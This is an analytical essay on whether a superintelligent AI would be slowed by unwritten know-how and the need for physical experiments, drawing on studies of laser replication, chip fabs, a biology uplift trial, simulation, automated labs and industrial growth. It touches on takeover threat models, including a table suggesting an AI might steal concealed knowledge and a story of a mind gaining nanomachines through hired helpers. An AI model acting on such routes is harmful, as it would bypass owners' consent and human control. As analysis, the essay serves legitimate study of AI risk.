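In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how a new gas laser spread from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to laboratories in Britain. The inventors had published the design, but no group that relied only on written sources got a laser to work. Groups also failed if their adviser had never built one, and some struggled at first even with help from a successful builder.

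Part of the trouble was the length of a wire. The laser needs a very sudden burst of current from a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. A longer wire has more inductance, which opposes changes in current and so slows the burst. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. Collins told Physics Today that people who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser copied the metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, so their wire was short even if they didn't know that its length mattered.

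Anyone who understood the problem could have explained it in a sentence. The fact was missing from the articles because nobody had recognised its importance, which is a different problem from a skill that words can't convey. Collins (2001) later distinguished five kinds of unwritten knowledge, in a study of why Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals. The last column of this table adds ways in which an AI might acquire each kind:

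| Kind of knowledge | Why the learner lacks it | How an AI might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or a journal has no room for it | Buy it, steal it or repeat the research |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear it | Ask a great many questions |
| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing or showing can | Study pictures and video |
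| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it matters | Record everything, then vary one thing at a time |
| Uncognised | The expert can't explain the skill, as with riding a bicycle | Practise with a body |

### Intel's "Copy Exactly"

Intel had a similar problem when moving work between its own plants, where nobody had a reason to keep secrets. When its engineers moved a new chipmaking process from the development plant to a factory, they used to adapt it to the local equipment and try to improve it. The share of chips that worked often fell. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which its engineer Chris McDonald described in the company's technical journal in 1998. The policy requires engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, including the machines, settings, suppliers and even details of the piping, unless this is physically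 impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. They then check that the inputs to each machine, its effect on the chips and the performance of the finished chips match those at the development plant.

If Intel's engineers had known exactly which details mattered, they could have copied those and ignored the rest. But a process with 500 settings has almost 125,000 pairs of settings that might affect each other, and testing every pair would cost far more than copying all 500 settings. Intel's policy of copying everything is therefore good evidence that a successful manufacturer doesn't fully understand its own factory. It is weaker evidence that nobody could, because Intel had little reason to pay for a complete explanation.

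Copy Exactly also supports the other side of the argument, because it let Intel reproduce a factory without understanding all of it. An automated industry could likewise copy any plant it could inspect, buying from any supplier willing to sell to it. An AI with only Intel's documents would find copying a factory much harder.

### Stolen chip documents and ballpoint pens

Dullien gives two examples from China in *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*. He first claims that stolen documents haven't taught China to make the most advanced chips. He assumes that state hackers have taken every document from the major chipmakers' computers, but gives no evidence. The Dutch newspaper NRC did report in 2023 that a group linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of the chip company NXP. But NXP doesn't make leading-edge processors, and outsiders can't tell how much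 anyone has taken from the companies that do.

Export controls are a rival explanation. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of many other chipmaking tools there.

The history of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, fits this explanation fairly well. By 2022 SMIC was making "7-nanometre" chips, about four years after the Taiwanese company TSMC. It used older machines, as TSMC had at first. In 2020 TSMC began selling the next major generation, made with ASML's ultraviolet machines. By the end of 2025, SMIC had improved its process but still hadn't caught up with that generation. SMIC seems to have got about as far as its equipment easily allowed. It also had help from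 experienced people, including its co-chief executive Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC.

Process knowledge matters even to a country that lacks the machines, because with ASML's documents and the know-how to use them, it could build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It generated the right kind of light but had not made a working chip, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. If the 2030 forecast is right, the former employees and the knowledge that the machine can work will have saved the team many years, but it will still have needed several years of trials.

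Samsung is a better comparison than China, since it can buy the same machines as TSMC and has plenty of money. Yet Korean newspapers have repeatedly reported that a much smaller share of its most advanced chips work than of TSMC's. Dullien is probably right that documents are not enough to make such chips, but China's difficulties don't show how much of the gap comes from missing know-how.

Dullien's second example is that few countries can make good, cheap ballpoint pen tips, and that China celebrated when it managed to in 2017. This is broadly correct. Chinese factories were already making tens of billions of pens a year, but they imported nearly all the steel for the tips and the precision machines that shaped it. In January 2017, Chinese state media announced that Taiyuan Iron and Steel, one of the world's largest makers of stainless steel, had produced a suitable steel after about five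 years of work.

An expert company with government support needed five years to reproduce a material that foreign companies had been selling for decades, which suggests that the steel was hard to make. China's late start is weak evidence of that difficulty. Imports cost the whole country only about $17 million a year, so steelmakers had little reason to make the steel until the government took an interest.

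### "The Goodhart Singularity"

If experienced companies struggle without the right know-how, an AI that learned mostly from text might struggle more. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a similar, general argument. Reed expects AI systems to automate AI research but doubts that this alone would quickly make them superhuman at everything else. He argues that, cut off from the world, they would keep improving on their own tests without getting much better at the tasks those tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

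Reed argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. For most jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice rather than the steps someone took and the results. Learning a job from this is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

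Reed argues that even if future AIs learn far more from each example, as people often reply, that won't help where there are no examples. He also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because AIs would have trouble judging whether they were improving at a task they didn't yet understand. In one comparison he cites, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half the programming solutions that an automatic grader accepted. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as which products they will buy.

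Reed's argument about markets doesn't carry over well to industry. Customers' preferences may depend on what a company offers them, but the melting point of a steel is the same whether or not anyone has measured it. An AI could learn it from one experiment, without selling anything. Reed's point about practice applies much better to factories, especially to the last two rows of the table above.

Much industrial data also exists but is private. Modern factories record millions of temperatures, pressures and faults, which their owners keep to themselves. Reed accepts that AI companies could get such data by deploying their systems throughout the economy or building their own businesses, and that robots would open up many more tasks. He therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence, but predicts a slower route to it. Its speed would depend on how many companies share their data and how many places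 an AI can practise in at once, and Reed doesn't estimate either.

### Novices with an AI in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested how far written advice from an AI can replace practical experience. The trial was run because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

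The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represented a complex biological procedure. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and let them try as often as they liked. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

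| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row compares four people with five, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the experts and skilled forecasters surveyed had expected 27% and 12%.

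So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

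AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

A lack of practical skill may not fully explain this contrast. More than half of the novices who had only the internet completed the cell-growing task, which was supposed to depend heavily on know-how that people normally learn from a mentor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In another task, many people failed before their manual skill could matter, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Participants first had to choose the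 right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as asking for the correct ones. But many had requested several components, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The other 31 people had already failed by choosing the wrong components or method.

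The chatbots had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might well show a larger benefit. But 17 people had a workable plan and still failed at the bench, and some of the other 31 might have failed there too, even with a workable plan.

Participants' skill at using the AI may have mattered too. Forty per cent of the AI group never gave the AI a picture to examine. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), suggests that such trials could underestimate what AI can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn to use it. But the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. The co-author also notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial, so the trial's results were out of date almost immediately.

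The trial is weaker evidence about an AI that works with skilled people. An experienced technician can spot bad advice and doesn't need lessons in handling equipment. No trial of this size has measured how much AI helps such a person at the bench.

### Recording what nobody wrote down

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. An AI could learn from demonstrations too, and could also watch the learner. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) describes smart glasses that film a task from the wearer's point of view, detect a missed step and demonstrate the correction. It also warns that a large collection of recordings does not prove that people learn better from them. A proper test would check what wearers can still do later without the glasses.

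Recordings could capture much of the knowledge that Collins found missing. A camera in each laboratory would have shown the length of the wire, which nobody thought to mention, and an AI comparing working lasers with failed ones might have noticed the difference. Robots with force sensors can record what cameras don't, such as how hard a worker presses or how a material feels. Robots can also share learned skills, so not every machine would need years to acquire the fifth kind of knowledge.

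An AI could also interview thousands of technicians and keep asking about details that no human colleague would have the patience to pursue. It could even pay skilled workers to do the job instead of learning their skills, which might also let industry grow before capable robots are plentiful. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists who often had to teach themselves practical skills, sometimes for a single experiment, liked the idea of an AI that could guide them by voice while their hands were busy. Most wanted it to stay quiet unless they were about to make a serious mistake, and one didn't want to lose the chance to do the work herself. All these methods depend on cooperation. Workers have to agree to wear the cameras and answer the questions, and some will see that they are training their replacements. A company that has spent billions learning to make chips has even less reason to share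 that knowledge.

Even a perfect recording of a factory would leave some questions open. If a plant has always kept its water at the same temperature, its records can't show what would happen at a different one. Intel's Copy Exactly policy makes this worse by removing the differences between factories that an AI could otherwise learn from. To find out whether the temperature matters, someone has to change it or calculate the effect from a reliable theory.

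## Could better reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

If a superintelligence could calculate how a new machine or material would behave, it could skip many of the trials that slow human engineers down. Yudkowsky argues that people need many experiments partly because they learn little from each one.

### How much a fast mind could learn from little data

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humans stand for a superintelligence and aliens stand for people today. The average human IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after about seven weeks people have received a single picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. Scientists analyse each picture while they wait for the next, and within a few pictures they have worked out much of the other universe's physics. The aliens sending the pictures are slow and rather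 dim. Humanity persuades them to provide internet access, reads their physics papers and pays one of them to mix some vials, whose contents assemble into nanomachines. From the first conversation, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In theory, each bit of data can rule out, on average, up to half of the remaining hypotheses, so twenty bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million. A photograph contains millions of bits.

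The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be about the wrong things. Once a few frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, further frames add almost no information. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives less than a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder than that attraction does. The video would show two apples falling side by side without getting closer, which, if anything, is evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure that attraction in the 1790s.

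The two positions partly agree. Yudkowsky accepts that data unrelated to a question can't help to answer it, and titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments. The story also shows the limits of pure thought. In it, the cleverest people on Earth spend ten years on analysis without ruling out one of their two leading theories, which the first 128 bits of the second picture then refute. The humans later learn a great deal from experiments that the aliens have already done. For an engineer, the question is whether existing data contain the answer to a particular problem. The data may well be enough to work out the basic laws of physics, but not to identify the impurities in a newly opened mine.

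### Ways to need fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the engineering objection more directly in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. But they list six ways to shorten the wait. The last column of this table adds the main obstacle to each:

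| Method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in old observations | Nobody may have recorded the relevant fact |
| Find a quicker test that is just as reliable | Some effects, such as slow corrosion, may have no quick substitute |
| Run many quick, rough tests in parallel | All the rough tests may share the same error |
| Combine several tests and untangle the results | The things under test may affect one another |
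| Build a faster test system | The system itself may take many experiments to develop |
| Build something that works whichever of the best guesses is right | The truth may be something nobody guessed |

Statisticians already test several factors in the same set of runs. If a process has seven settings, each either high or low, trying every combination takes 128 runs. Eight well-chosen runs can estimate the effect of each setting, as long as that effect doesn't depend on the other settings. If it does, eight runs can't separate the effects, and the engineer needs more runs or a theory of how the settings interact.

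Yudkowsky and Soares imagine speeding up tests with a bacterium that makes every drug an AI selects for testing, or one that takes instructions by radio. Either would save a lot of time once it existed. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget because better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years. This is good evidence that clever people work on whatever is slowing them down. But the project still took 13 years, and much of the work was similar measurements that laboratories could make at the same time.

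Another of their examples is space probes, which engineers take great care to get right the first time because they can't easily try again. Such care does reduce failed launches, but engineers also spend years testing the parts on the ground, in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables, so they replace a few very expensive trials with many cheaper ones.

General relativity is a better example of reasoning ahead of the data. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, until the solar eclipse of 1919. But Einstein finished the theory in 1915. The eight years count from 1911, when he published a prediction that the sun would bend starlight by about half the amount he later calculated. He corrected the prediction by reasoning, before anyone had measured the bending. He also knew that the final theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had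 found using well over a century of observations.

The sixth method resembles what engineers did in 1977 with an early GPS test satellite. They gave its clock a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days, saw roughly the drift that Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on. This was easy because there were only two possibilities. A design that has to work for ten possible answers to each of three independent questions must handle 1,000 combinations.

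### What simulations get wrong

In principle, quantum mechanics can predict how any ordinary material behaves. The difficulty is the cost of the calculation. An exact method has to consider every way of distributing a molecule's electrons among the available orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. If there are as many orbitals as electrons, and half the electrons have each of the two possible spins, the number of arrangements grows like this:

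| Electrons | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 |
| 20 | 34 billion |
| 40 | 19 billion trillion |

Storing one number for each arrangement of 40 electrons would take about 150 billion terabytes. In 2024 researchers at Fujitsu carried out an exact calculation for propane, which has 11 atoms, using a crude set of orbitals. The calculation included 1.3 trillion arrangements and was the largest of its kind at the time.

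Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement. Doubling the number of atoms makes a typical calculation only about eight times longer, but its errors are commonly a few kilocalories per mole, the unit chemists often use for the energy of a reaction. An error of size E in the energy barrier to a reaction multiplies the predicted speed by:

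e^(E/RT)

At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's calculated energy barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about five. An error of 3 makes it wrong by a factor of about 160. A catalyst that makes the right product 99% of the time may differ from one that does so 95% of the time by only about 1 kilocalorie per mole, so the error can easily be larger than the difference the chemist is looking for. Errors partly cancel when chemists compare similar reactions, so these calculations are still useful for choosing what to test.

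Turbulence causes a similar problem on a larger scale. A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and a simulation that follows all of them needs roughly 1,000 times as much computing for a flow ten times as fast. Engineers usually simulate only the larger eddies or the average flow, and use fitted formulas for the rest. One example is the train in a side wind from Dullien's *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*. Dullien claims, without citing a source, that engineers still have to check such simulations against experiments. This is plausible because the force on the train depends on where the air breaks away from its surface, and approximate methods can put that point in the wrong place.

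Dullien also points out that nobody can accurately simulate a tap splashing into a sink. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic flow. If they double every second, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten seconds. But this example is less relevant, because an engineer designing a sink doesn't need to know where each drop will land. Averages such as the total drag on a vehicle are often much easier to predict.

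Lee debated the issue with a reader in the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that any simulation of a rocket launch has to simplify, and that only a physical test can show whether the simplifications are safe. He added that a supplier might deliver a part that differs from its specification. The reader answered that an AI could check its simulations against the records of past tests, and that engineers build skyscrapers successfully without first building a series of prototypes that collapse.

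Skyscrapers show that the first full-sized version of a design can work. But their builders use familiar steel and concrete, follow rules based on earlier failures and allow generous safety margins. They also usually test scale models of very tall towers in wind tunnels. The RAND study likewise found that plants performed far better when their design data came from earlier plants rather than theory. Simulation seems to replace tests most reliably when a new design resembles things people have already tested.

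### AlphaFold and the data behind it

AlphaFold, a program made by Google DeepMind, is probably the best case of computation replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, regards AlphaFold's success as a proof of principle because decades of careful physical modelling had achieved much less.

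AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, an archive founded in 1971, rather than from the laws of physics alone. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of roughly $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. Two amino acids that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded shape. Its predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

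This supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data can contain answers that people have failed to extract, but it also shows how much data extracting them can take. Industry has no public archive on why catalysts, furnaces and chemical plants fail that is comparable in size and quality to AlphaFold's training data. In a 2023 paper, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory measurements and gave their conclusion in the title, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*.

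### How much faster thinking would speed up a project

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to and from a shop and one hour shopping. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the total from three hours to 1.2, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

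Suppose thinking takes up 70% of an engineering project and experiments take up the other 30%. If an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the project becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3, times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on this. Speeding up the experiments as well makes a great difference:

| Speed of experiments | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.3 times faster |
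| 2 times faster | 6.6 times faster |
| 5 times faster | 16 times faster |
| 25 times faster | 79 times faster |

Running a fifth as many experiments in sequence saves as much time as running each one five times faster. Both sides can therefore accept the formula and still disagree completely about the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to notice that experiments are slowing it down and find ways round them, while Dullien expects many physical processes to be hard to get round. How much time can be saved depends on what takes up the experimental time. Robots can eliminate queues and work through nights and weekends, but they can't make a crystal grow faster without changing the conditions, which might produce a different crystal.

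Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply similar arithmetic to a 36-month biomedical project. They assume 24 months of mental work and 12 months of physical work, including three months of biological processes, such as cell growth, that cannot be sped up. If the mental work became 100 times faster, the project would take 12.2 months. If the rest of the physical work also became 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and the biological processes would account for 83% of that. With those three months fixed, no AI could make the project more than 12 times faster.

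The factors of 100 and 25 come from the more impressive results in the scientific literature, which often concern a single task under good conditions. One automated system ran 688 chemical experiments in eight days, but it handled 16 samples at once, so each experiment did not become 40 times faster. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues asked about their own projects thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was too optimistic. The researchers classed 73% of their project time as mental work, but this includes ethics approval and peer review, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people, so faster thinking would not automatically shorten it.

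### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, by asking what its marginal return is for each task, meaning how much a little more of it would help. Extra pilots, for example, don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that can limit even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaos and complexity, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

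Some of these limits weaken with time. A cleverer physicist would still need data from a bigger particle accelerator to choose between theories, but might build the accelerator sooner. Amodei therefore expects AI to run into many obstacles at first and gradually find ways round them. He predicts AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is "very skeptical" that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work first time.

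A tenfold speed-up is fairly modest by the standard of Amdahl's law, because in the engineering example it would require experiments to become only about three times faster. Amodei also expects many discoveries to be independent, so AIs could pursue them in parallel.

Amodei cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence that biology is short of ideas. Scientists first noticed the bacterial DNA behind it in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Better thinking would surely have shortened that period. But researchers also needed DNA sequences from many more bacteria and viruses to work out what the bacterial DNA was for, a 2007 experiment to show that it protects bacteria from viruses, and further laboratory work to find the parts that do the cutting. It is unknown how much of the delay came from missed ideas and how much from missing data. Amodei's forecast is also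 specifically about biology, where a new tool can spread to thousands of existing laboratories. It does not cover how much faster factories could improve.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

Self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses experiments and robots run them, provide some direct evidence on whether AI can speed up experiments. The algorithm typically fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to estimate how good each untested option might be and how uncertain that estimate is, and picks the most promising option.

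Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit of self-driving labs. They define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the lab's algorithm needs. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. One laboratory, which printed and crushed small plastic structures, found tougher designs with 18 times fewer experiments than a search over a regular grid of 600.

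The factor of 6 comes mostly from comparisons with choosing experiments at random, which no competent engineer would do, so it doesn't show that a whole engineering project would go 16 times faster or more. Only seven of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list came from new physical experiments, and the rest came from past data or computer models.

Comparisons with people are rarer and less dramatic. In a simple search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and an algorithm needed ten. Another study used past data on a chemical reaction to compare an algorithm with 50 expert chemists. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In all these studies, researchers had chosen which variables to search, usually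 no more than ten, so the results don't show whether an algorithm would identify one they had left out.

Other laboratories make each experiment more informative. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. The system keeps changing the conditions and takes a reading every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle before measuring it. It collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method. This is a small, real example of Yudkowsky and Soares's faster test system.

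In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a larger system in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the best mixture cut the cost of making one test protein by about 40% from the previous record. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in parallel, but GPT-5 still had to wait for one round's results before it could use them to design the next. The project also tested only one protein.

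The scope of such systems is growing. *JARVIS* (2026) presents an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards, and *LabEvolver* (2026) describes one that controls laboratory robots and learns from physical experience without retraining its underlying model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that well-integrated laboratories can still perform only a narrow range of mechanical tasks, while more dexterous robots are hard to connect to an agent.

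### The dispute over A-Lab

The best-known automated laboratory also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an experiment has worked. A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials that a computer has predicted. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. An algorithm infers from the X-ray pattern what the product is, and adjusts the recipe if it isn't the target material. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new materials out of 58 targets. The laboratory had run by itself for 17 days and done 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World.

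Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products and concluded that none was new. The algorithm had often misinterpreted the X-ray patterns. A more basic flaw was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in a crystal, whereas in many real materials two elements share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the supposedly new materials were probably known ones with this kind of disorder.

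Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In January 2026 the team published a correction in *Nature* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*), explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction system and not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, stood by 36 of the 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive.

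A-Lab therefore made many of its targets without human help, but its record is poor evidence that automated laboratories can discover materials quickly. The robots did the physical work well enough. The main errors were in prediction and interpretation, and a more capable AI might fix them. But the disorder problem has persisted in newer software. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, describes a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen program predicted with an ordered structure. When chemists made it, its atoms were disordered.

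### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 shows what happens when checking an answer takes few resources. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The attempts on the other 3,600 or so used only computing time. A chemical company could not afford to build 4,000 pilot plants to learn something useful from 372 of them.

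The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a sign error. By comparison, A-Lab's correction took more than two years.

In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed another AI result, a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. This suggests that the AI's reasoning did more than speed up trial and error. An AI with the same skill might choose physical experiments much better than today's algorithms do, but each experiment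 would still take as long as the material or machine required.

Better mathematics could also make simulation faster. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The result is a reason to be cautious about calling any calculation permanently out of reach, although it does not provide a fast way to simulate molecules. Nobody has proved that accurate calculations must be impractically slow for the particular molecules and materials engineers use. If an AI found a fast method, chemists could skip many of the experiments they now do to compare catalysts.

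## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

An AI that could skip many experiments would still have to build things in quantity. Several researchers have estimated how fast it could do this, mostly by assuming that it invents nothing new and that robots take over the work in existing kinds of factories. On that assumption, they calculate that industry could double about once a year. The world economy, growing at its usual 2 to 3% a year, takes 23 to 35 years to double.

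### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who describe it as rough. They expect an industrial explosion to have three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, machines too small to see build things at atomic scale.

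Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI brought everyone up to these standards, and displaced office workers doubled the manual workforce, output would rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

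These factors probably overlap, because good workers are part of what makes the best firms productive. The extra workers would also need machines. Figures in the physicist Damon Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) imply that running American plants for all 168 hours of the week would only roughly double their output. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from new or faster machines, which take time to build.

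For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. (The note's summary prints both formulas upside down, but the calculations are the right way up.) The first method divides the value of American manufacturers' plant and equipment by the value the manufacturers add each year. The note gives these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, but must mean trillions. Binder puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturers own far more than one five-thousandth of it. The slip doesn't affect the answer, because only the ratio matters:

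5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This is how long manufacturers would take to produce as much value as their capital is worth. If they reinvested everything continuously, the new factories would help to build the next ones, and the doubling time would fall to about 1.4 years. If they also had to replace the 10% of their capital that wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar make neither adjustment, but they think better management by AI could make factories two to four times as productive. They conclude that the number of robots could double in roughly a year or less. The method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the manufacturers, and these would have to grow too.

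The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar recognise that robots could not double that fast. The $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the manufacturer expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to cover the cost of a great deal of new factory space. Building factories in weeks instead of years would also cost much more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the doubling time to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries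 are part of a robot's cost.

They put less weight on this second estimate. For their overall conclusion, the main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years".

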